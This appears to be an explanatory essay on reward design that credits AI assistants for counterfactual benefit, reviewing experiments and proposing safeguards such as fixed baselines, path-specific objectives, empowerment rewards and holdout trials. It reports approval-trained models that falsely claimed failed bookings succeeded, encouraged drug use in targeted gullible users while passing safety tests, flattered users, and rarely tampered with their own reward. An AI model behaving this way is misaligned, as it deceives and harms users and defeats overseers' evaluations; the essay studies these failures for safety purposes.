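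with practice: 14(1 − p) + 10p = 14 − 4p,

without practice: 15(1 − p) + 6p = 15 − 9p.

The two are equal when p is 0.2. If the assistant is unavailable on fewer than one day in five, she produces more by letting the skill lapse. A fall in unaided performance is therefore not harmful in itself, and an experiment that finds one does not by itself show that people are worse off.

The calculation leaves out some uses of a skill. Liu and colleagues argue that children need to master fractions and reading before they can learn algebra or critical reasoning, even though these may seem like tasks people could leave to tools. A skill can also improve work done with AI. For example, a doctor still has to steer the camera and decide whether a spot the AI has marked is an adenoma. In both cases, losing the skill would lower performance even if the assistant were always available.

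Keeping a skill also lets a worker stop using the assistant if its terms get worse. If the supplier starts charging the equivalent of 7 units a day, the worker who kept practising would have 7 left after paying but could produce 10 alone, so she would cancel. The worker who stopped practising would have 8 left after paying but could produce only 6 alone, so she would pay. Losing the skill could therefore leave a worker worse off even if the assistant never failed.

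Under a withdrawal comparison, the assistant scores 9 points a day if the worker lets the skill lapse and 4 if she keeps it, no matter how often she has to work alone. When the assistant is almost always available, letting the skill lapse earns the higher score and is also better for her. If the assistant were unavailable half the time, letting the skill lapse would reduce her average output from 12 units to 10.5, but the assistant would still score 9 instead of 4.

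## Language models trained on user approval or on measured gains

None of the skill-loss experiments trained a system on a withdrawal comparison. In the closest training experiments, the reward was either user approval, such as a thumbs-up on a reply, or a measured gain, such as a student's improvement under Macina and colleagues' tutors.

User approval measures how a user reacts, without comparing the outcome to what would have happened otherwise, so it differs from counterfactual benefit. Training on approval is still relevant because a system can earn more approval while leaving people worse off, and researchers have studied whether training leads systems to do this. Neither these experiments nor the related studies of real users document a case in which an AI harmed a person's fallback in order to be credited with helping.

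### A thumbs-up for a failed booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made the chat model more likely to respond as it had in the conversations with the best feedback and less likely to respond as it had in those with the worst. The updated model then held new conversations for the next round.

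The users talked through a personal problem as if with a therapist, asked whether to try something harmful, asked about politics, or wanted help with a booking. The researchers built flaws into the feedback. For example, a user who wanted to return to drugs approved of replies that encouraged it. The experiment therefore tests whether training finds such flaws, and gives little evidence of how common they are among real people.

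Harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence in the therapy conversations and agreed with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to react badly if the model mentioned it. The trained model claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models from another family, Gemma 2.

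Suppose the trip is worth 10 to the user, who would have booked it on the airline's website without the assistant. If the assistant reports the error, the user books on the website and still gets 10, so the assistant's benefit is zero. If it claims success, the user has no ticket and is 10 worse off than in the fixed comparison, which has no assistant, but still gives it a thumbs-up. The lie also damages the user's fallback of booking on the website, since people who think they have a ticket don't look for another. But that damage adds nothing to the model's reward, which comes from the user's belief that the booking worked.

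A withdrawal comparison would not detect the lie either. If the assistant were removed right after lying, the user would still believe the ticket existed and still miss the trip, so the score would be 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for honesty.

Talking the user out of the trip is closer to manipulating a comparison, because it lowers the standard by which the user judges the assistant. A user who no longer wants to travel has less reason to mind that the booking failed.

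### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Background notes described most as independent and the rest as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only the second group approved of harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes didn't call anyone gullible, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

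Such targeting is hard to detect in averages. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% exploitable users. A company that tracked only its users' average benefit could miss the same harm.

Two remedies worked poorly. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, where they made up as much as three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

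The researchers then had a different model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter they tried was best in every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the trained model from learning to falsely claim success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

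The experiment had no real users and rewarded the model over only one or two turns of conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase much. Dependence usually takes longer than that to develop, so the model had no chance to learn that fostering it might increase its reward.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) have since trained a model on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they used the "Love" reactions that people can leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a Love reaction, so they used a million examples to train a separate model to predict which replies would get one. They used its predictions as one of three rewards in training the chatbot, alongside ratings of helpfulness and safety. They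 then randomly assigned users of the live product to three versions of the chatbot.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The trained versions were more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also began saying goodbye before people had finished, sometimes in every reply. People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

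This behavior exploited an approval signal, but it did not look like an attempt to keep people talking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations. Han and colleagues did not report whether users became dependent.

Their reasons for choosing hearts as a signal are more relevant to dependence. People who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, and Han and colleagues suggest retention itself as a signal for future work. Retention figures include both people who come back because the assistant is useful and people who come back because they can no longer manage without it. A company that chose between model versions by retention could therefore reward dependence without meaning to. The Meta experiment does not show that this has happened.

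*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Better performance with these audiences consistently went along with more harmful behaviour.

### Where flattery comes from

Approval training can increase flattery, but it doesn't have to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the usual method, in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences between replies and then train the chatbot to score well on it. To a first approximation, training makes the chatbot endorse a user's mistaken belief more often if the reward model gives endorsing replies a higher average score than other replies, and less often if it gives them a lower one. Bias in the human preferences can cause endorsing replies to score higher. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for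 agreement from the reward so that training doesn't make agreement more common.

A chatbot may have learned some of its flattery before it was trained on user approval. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one earlier study found sycophancy in models that had only been trained to predict text, but a later test on OpenAI's models of that kind did not reproduce the result.

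Whatever causes it, flattery may affect a user's relationships with people they could otherwise turn to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In the 2025 preprint of the study, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict.

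If people acted on those intentions, they could end up with fewer friends to consult and more reason to consult the chatbot. This is the closest the evidence on approval comes to showing a weakened fallback. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after one conversation, not what later happened to their relationships. They also compared models that flattered with models that didn't, and this comparison doesn't show that any model flattered people because isolating them brought a reward.

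### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related harms in ordinary use by studying 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

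It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. A conversation counts as severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion, or the user systematically hands moral judgements over to the assistant or lets it make many decisions in different parts of life. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because the two ratings would count as agreeing even if one was moderate and the other severe.

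Sharma and colleagues found the potential for severely distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. When they included moderate cases, the share reached about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% for software development.

They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

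Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated such conversations in a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it.

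These ratings show that approval is an unreliable warning of this kind of harm, particularly when people don't realise they have been misled. We can't conclude from them that approval caused the harm, because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who left ratings, or people becoming more willing to confide in the assistant.

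To test more directly what training would encourage, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. They sampled up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and picked the one scored highest by a standard preference model, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking from more replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. On these artificial prompts, at least, the preference model neither encouraged disempowerment, as the raw thumbs-up figures might suggest it would, nor discouraged it.

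Sharma and colleagues leave most loss of skill out of their definition of disempowerment. They give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars, and they count such a loss only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. This is reasonable because people can be better off letting a skill go. But it means we can learn almost nothing from the rates above about the worker whose unaided output fell from 10 units to 6, or about any other loss that would raise an assistant's score under a withdrawal comparison. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not have observed a gradual decline.

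It did record reliance as a circumstance that might make disempowerment more likely. In the most severe cases, users said they could not get through the day without the assistant. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. A single transcript can't show whether they lost that support before or after they came to rely on the assistant.

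### Attachment to companion chatbots

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a pattern of using the system in place of one's own judgement and learning. Overdependence can also be emotional, and researchers have studied this form in randomised trials.

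In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions expressed emotion, claimed to have had their own experiences and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

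In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions adjusted to avoid relationships. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened with time. They also relied on the AI slightly more and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people with the other versions.

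Suppose a company applied a withdrawal comparison to feelings, measuring its chatbot's benefit by how much sadder people feel when they have to stop using it. The relationship-seeking versions would score about 6 points higher, although their users were no healthier. The higher score would come entirely from those users feeling worse when they stopped.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics.

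The trial provides good evidence of how relationship-seeking behaviour affects people, but it does not show where the behaviour comes from. The researchers suspect that training on approval encourages it, since developers usually collect preferences after single conversations, when its appeal is greatest. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because the researchers produced the behaviour directly instead of training the model on approval.

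Results from other trials are more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Conversation topics were randomised, and personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance, but they compared them with conversations about politics, so the two results don't directly conflict.

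The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats. Returning to an activity is therefore weak evidence of an unhealthy attachment to it.

The same review describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative replies, including appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. These replies increased engagement. A guilt appeal makes leaving feel worse without making staying better, so it resembles worsening a comparison. But as the review describes it, the audit does not trace the replies to a training reward, and designers could have written this behaviour into the apps' instructions.

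Longer-term evidence comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with different personalities, and links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Losing human contact would leave a person with less to fall back on. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey about a year later, and the researchers could correct for the dropouts only with a statistical model. People may also turn to chatbots because they are already losing touch with friends. One user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be talking to an AI because it felt as if she had no one else. That feeling could be a cause of her reliance or a result of it.

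### Agents that could change the reference

Developers also score AI agents on improvement over a reference, such as how much faster their code runs than an existing program. An agent that can affect the reference has the same kind of incentive as an assistant under a withdrawal comparison. The experiments above don't establish whether trained agents act on this incentive. Macina and colleagues fixed their tutors' reference beforehand, so the tutors couldn't lower it. In the nearest result, which Williams and colleagues cite, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models that had learned to flatter went on to tamper with their own reward only in very rare cases, even after a series of training tasks designed to lead up to it. Tampering with a reward also differs from making a reference worse.

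## Safeguards and what each leaves open

An AI rewarded for counterfactual benefit gains from worsening the comparison only if its actions can affect the comparison and the reward reflects that effect. Designers can target either condition. The earlier cases included some narrow fixes. Telescoping rewards count the same gain only once, inaction rollouts penalise an agent when it creates a danger, and the harm-penalised utility gives losses extra weight. Entitlement baselines do not depend on what the agent would otherwise have done, and caps limit how much improvement a firm can sell. Broader safeguards prevent the AI from affecting the comparison, remove its incentive to influence particular things, reward what people can do, test people without it, or set rules that limit reliance on the AI.

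### Put the comparison out of the agent's reach

Economists faced a similar problem when they looked for payments that would give people a reason to report honestly how much they value a public decision. Under a rule that Theodore Groves worked out in the 1970s, each person receives the total value that everyone else reports for the chosen option, plus or minus an amount that does not depend on their own report. This restriction on the last amount is the Groves condition. Each person then ends up with

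own value + value to everyone else + a term their report cannot affect,

so they do best when the total value is as large as possible, and honest reports achieve that.

Suppose a town is choosing where to put a bus stop. A stop by the library is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Bo or Cy. A stop by the market is worth 6 to Bo, 3 to Cy and nothing to Ann. The library wins by 10 to 9. In a common version of the rule, the town charges Ann the 9 that the others would have had without her, which leaves her with a gain of 1. Her gain equals the town's total value with her minus its best total without her, so it is a counterfactual benefit. She can't increase it by exaggerating, because her report doesn't affect the 9.

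The guarantee covers what people report but not what they do before the vote. If Ann had the pavement outside the market dug up a week earlier, a stop there might be worth only 5 to Bo and Cy. The town would still choose the library, but Ann would pay 5 instead of 9. To prevent this, the town would have to value the market stop before she could interfere with it.

Difference rewards apply the same idea to teams of learning agents. An early version appears in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, where simulated agents each chose a night of the week to go out. The reward compared the actual week with one in which a single agent's choice was held fixed. Agents trained this way reached the best overall pattern of attendance. A conventional alternative produced very poor results that got worse as learning went on.

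It is easy to remove one agent from a simulated week and compare the results. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this calculation requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset to try the default action. A person who has used an assistant for a year cannot be reset to see how the year would have gone without it.

An agent's past actions can also raise its difference reward when agents depend on one another. Suppose two agents can each earn 5 for a team alone and 10 together, so each has a difference reward of 5. The first agent then reorganises the shared files so that only it can open them. The team still earns 10, but it would earn nothing without the first agent, whose difference reward rises to 10. The second agent still gets 5, so the two credits add up to 15, more than the team earned. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026)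 gives a three-agent example with the same kind of surplus, in which the credits are 6, 6 and 3.

The Shapley value avoids the surplus by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. In the two-agent example, locking the files raises the first agent's Shapley value from 5 to 7.5, so the incentive is half as large but remains. Computing the average for a team of n agents also takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ evaluations, or 512 for a team of ten, while a difference reward takes one.

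### Compare with leaving decisions to a person

Vanessa Kosoy's baseline uses a person's decisions as the default. In delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can hand any action to an external adviser. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Kosoy proved a limit on how far such an agent falls short of the best performance, even in environments with traps. Kosoy later proposed a reference value, which Marklund and colleagues describe as the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human and consider closely related to their own baseline, in which nobody deploys an agent.

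Under this default, an AI that takes over a car at speed is compared with a person driving, so it doesn't get credit for avoiding a crash at every bend, as it would if the default were doing nothing. But the comparison still depends on when delegation begins. The worker in the earlier example would produce 10 units a day if the assistant had delegated everything from the first day, but only 6 if it starts delegating after the worker's skills have slipped.

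Kosoy uses the baseline as a limit instead of subtracting it. The AI tries to maximise the user's welfare, subject to a requirement that it can always meet by delegating. An assistant whose reward is the worker's actual output gains nothing directly by lowering the baseline from 10 to 6. It could still benefit indirectly, because a lower baseline would permit plans that the original limit ruled out.

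An AI that always delegated would be safe but useless, so Kosoy describes an alternative. The AI considers the actions that the user might have taken, ranks them by the user's estimate of success, and picks at random from the best ones. Suppose the user's ordinary conduct has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting that estimate, for example by leading someone to enter false information. Choosing from the best tenth can raise the chance to at most 1 in 100. The AI can take only actions that the user might have taken. Kosoy accepts this restriction for the sake of safety, but notes that the method only proves that the limit can be met, and that better strategies may exist.

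Any comparison fixed in advance also goes out of date. After three years with an assistant, a worker may have a different job, to which the original figure of 10 units no longer applies. If the company updates the figure by testing current users without the assistant, it is making a withdrawal comparison. It can avoid this by testing similar people who never had the assistant, if it has kept such a group.

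### Cut the path through the protected variable

A designer who can't fix the comparison can try to make the agent ignore its influence on whatever determines the comparison. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a method for parts of the world they call "delicate", meaning hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Their main example is a person's preferences. Few designers would want to specify which preferences people should have, but a designer can train a recommender so that it has no incentive to change them.

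To apply the method to the worker's assistant, treat the worker's unaided ability as the delicate variable. The assistant's choice of how to help can affect its reward along these paths:

- way of helping → output with the assistant → reward
- way of helping → unaided ability → withdrawal comparison → reward
- way of helping → unaided ability → output after the assistant leaves → reward

Only the second path rewards damage. The method removes the arrow from "way of helping" to "unaided ability", which appears in both the second and third paths. The designer chooses a default, such as giving no help, and forecasts the worker's ability under it. The designer then simulates each way of helping, but calculates the reward as if ability had followed the forecast. The assistant therefore optimises for a world in which it cannot change what the worker can do alone.

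Suppose the forecast is a steady 10 units a day, and the reward is the worker's output over 100 days with the assistant and 100 days without it. This example leaves out the withdrawal comparison because holding the worker's ability at 10 units a day would make that comparison the same for every way of helping.

| Way of assisting | Output with the assistant | Actual output afterwards | Actual total | Total that the objective counts |
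|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Help that erodes skill | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Help that teaches | 1,400 | 1,300 | 2,700 | 2,400 |

The assistant no longer gains by eroding the worker's skill, but it has no incentive to protect that skill either. Eroding and teaching tie at 2,400 under the objective, although the worker produces 700 more units with teaching. If eroding help were slightly faster, at 16 units a day, the objective would count 2,600 and rank it first, even though the worker would actually produce 2,200, which is 300 fewer than with ordinary help. A fixed comparison that kept measuring for all 200 days would have ranked teaching first, because it leaves the third path in place.

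One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows the same indifference. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent trained with the person's position as the delicate variable takes the long path, because its objective is calculated as if the person stays put whatever the agent does. But if the agent sometimes acts at random and happens to push the person in, it then takes the short path and has no reason to pull the person out.

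Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated content recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and a recommender scores better when their tastes are predictable. Protecting users' preferences did not meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random changed users' tastes somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing them the same topics.

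For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that the method makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do damage. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already withstand influence from many directions. Unaided ability seems less stable, since participants in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments did worse alone after using an AI that nobody had rewarded for weakening them. Cutting the path would remove any extra loss caused by the incentive, but would not prevent losses like this one, which occur without it.

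The method is also demanding to apply, because the designer must draw the causal graph, observe the protected variable and decide what deserves protection. No experiment can measure the required quantity, except for single-step effects, because nobody can observe a worker who received a year of help but has the ability they would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a simulation can supply it, and that rougher substitutes, such as freezing the variable at its starting value, still remove the incentive. A poor forecast would then make the help less useful, but it would not give the assistant a reason to change the worker's ability.

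### Let the agent discover the standard but not choose it

An agent may have to learn the comparison rather than receive it from the designer. Suppose an assistant asks its user how long each task would have taken without help, and earns credit for the time saved. It could ask when the user is tired, or phrase the question to get a high estimate. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem of agents that learn a goal while already pursuing it in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

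A learning process is "riggable" if the agent's actions can shift, on average, the standard the process ends up with. It is "uninfluenceable" if the standard depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not change it. Some processes are neither riggable nor uninfluenceable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory stays at one half, but whichever colour it plays, it now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

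Armstrong and colleagues tested agents on a small grid, where an agent could ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the banker's money earned 10 and reaching the doctor's stethoscope earned 1, but only if that was the right career. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and split its reward evenly between the careers if it asked neither. The comparison agent used the answer the mother would have given under a fixed default policy, and the researchers treated her answer as correct.

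| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own standard | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent wasted four steps walking to the mother and back for an answer it could already predict. In the second, it went straight for the money and avoided both parents, because hearing "doctor" would have lowered its reward. An assistant could similarly avoid finding out that its user was quick at a task.

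Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with a reward written in an envelope. An agent can't affect a reward that someone wrote down an hour ago. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the reward is what someone *would have* written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is not evidence about the reward. For counterfactual benefit, the first case corresponds to a measurement taken before the assistant arrives, the second to a withdrawal comparison, and the third to the world in which nobody ever deployed the assistant.

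A standard that the agent can't influence is also hard for people to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle the details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They hope for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to change, though no one has found one yet.

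A separate forecaster could supply the comparison, but it would also need a safeguard against influencing the outcomes it predicts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) describes a system that predicts that a share will be worthless in a week. If enough people believe the prediction, the company may collapse and make it true. A "counterfactual oracle" has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions because its reward depends on how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it. A company could train a forecaster of unaided performance this way by scoring it only on people who never see its forecasts. The assistant can't be scored this way because its benefit can only be measured when people receive its help.

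### Reward what people can do

All these methods try to repair the term that the reward subtracts. A designer can also drop the subtraction and reward an assistant for how much its user is able to do. Researchers often measure this with "empowerment", which is high when a person's choices make a large difference to what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it over H steps as

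E(s) = I(A; S′ | s),

where s is the current state, A is the sequence of actions the person takes over the next H steps, and S′ is the state at the end. The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing the actions tells us about the resulting state. If someone in a corridor chooses equally often among eight unlocked doors, each leading to a different room, their empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If only one door opens, it is zero.

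An assistant does not need to know which room the person wants, so it can't misread their goal or gain from changing it. Damaging the fallback also brings no direct reward, because the reward calculation subtracts nothing. But the outcome depends on whether the designer counts power that relies on the assistant. In the example below, a person chooses each available result equally often.

| Way of assisting | Results within reach, assisted | Results within reach, alone | Empowerment, assisted | Empowerment, alone | Gap |
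|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 16 | 4 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Help that erodes skill | 16 | 2 | 4 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Help that teaches | 8 | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

Rewarding the gap between assisted and unaided empowerment would bring back the incentive to worsen the comparison. If assisted empowerment is rewarded instead, help that erodes a person's skills scores the same as ordinary help, so the assistant is again indifferent to lost skill. Rewarding unaided empowerment ranks teaching first, but gives no credit for the extra results that ordinary help makes possible while it is available. For example, a wheelchair would count as empowering only if it also improved the user's walking.

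The wheelchair example suggests that borrowed power should count, but an assistant's supplier, unlike a wheelchair's, can change its terms or what the assistant agrees to do. A reasonable compromise is to weight the figures with and without the assistant according to how often the person will have to manage alone. If p is the share of time alone, ordinary help scores 4 − 2p, eroding help 4 − 3p and teaching 3. Any p above zero puts ordinary help ahead of eroding help, which otherwise ties with it, and teaching comes first once p exceeds one half. The designer should set p in advance, because an assistant that could make itself more available would otherwise reduce the weight on what the person can do alone.

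Yang and colleagues calculate the user's empowerment with the assistant acting, so power that depends on the assistant's help counts in full. Their main concern is the effect on other people. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. The user and bystander each tried to reach goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

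| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The bystander's empowerment was not part of the assistant's reward, so the assistant had no reason to harm the bystander. But it sometimes stood on the bystander's goal, or built a narrow passage and waited in it. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it in place because the user's goal never appeared there.

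Freezing produced the largest difference between the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already modeled the bystander as moving at random. These explanations are plausible but untested. Greater ability did not consistently lead to more harm, which suggests that the assistant's objective mattered at least as much as its abilities.

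The rates also depend on the baseline. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's loss against an assistant that acts at random, not against having no assistant. Where freezing was possible, a random assistant would presumably sometimes freeze the bystander too, which lowers the baseline. The 27% in that row may therefore understate how often the bystander would have been better off with no assistant.

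These results also matter for the user, who would often have to turn to other people if the assistant failed. Yang and colleagues describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it hard for the rest of the team to coordinate. A manager whose team can no longer get things done has fewer people to fall back on.

One remedy is to reward the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached their goals. The designer must choose how much weight each person gets, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

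Empowerment can also be a poor measure of what is good for a person. Eight doors to empty rooms count as much as eight doors to useful ones, and someone who always makes the same choice scores zero under this version, however free they are. Counting useful results instead would require the assistant to learn what the person values, and the designer would again have to stop the assistant from influencing what it learns.

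### Test people without the AI

To find out how its users are doing, a company needs two kinds of measurement that none of the safeguards so far provides. In an AI-free test, people who normally use the assistant work without it. In a randomised holdout, randomly chosen people don't receive the assistant at all, so their performance shows what would probably have happened to the others without it.

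AI-free tests and holdouts are easy to confuse because both measure performance without AI. For the worker whose skills slipped, a company that ran only AI-free tests would report a benefit of 8 units a day, although half of that only makes up for lost skill. A company that ran only a holdout would find the true gain of 4 units but miss the dependence. Running both reveals dependence, whatever its cause, and a holdout that starts before a problem arises also shows whether the problem was manufactured.

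Holdouts leave some people without a useful tool and can require many participants. If workers' daily output typically varies by 5 units around the average, a company needs about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1 unit, and about 1,600 to detect half a unit. Loss of skill may take months to appear, and by then people in the holdout may be using another assistant, so the company would be measuring its advantage over a competitor.

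A harder problem is spillover, where the two groups affect each other. Suppose a town has 100 people looking for work and 60 jobs. Without a programme, 60% of them find work. If a programme helps 50 of them with their applications and 35 of those find jobs, only 25 jobs are left for the other 50 people. A trial comparing the two groups would show employment of 70% against 50%, a gain of 20 points, but the programme has created no jobs. Half of the measured gain is a real advantage for the people it helped, and the other half is a loss to the comparison group.

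*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial designed to detect this. The trial tested job-placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in France. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to be helped: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. Within each market, they then chose at random who would receive the help. This let them compare people who went without help in markets that had the programme with people in markets that had none.

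After eight months, unemployed people assigned to the programme were more likely to have found a stable job than those not assigned to it. But the gains did not last, and they seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who had received no help. This displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme appeared to have very little net benefit. A trial within a single city could not have shown this displacement, because everyone in its comparison group would have faced the same extra competition.

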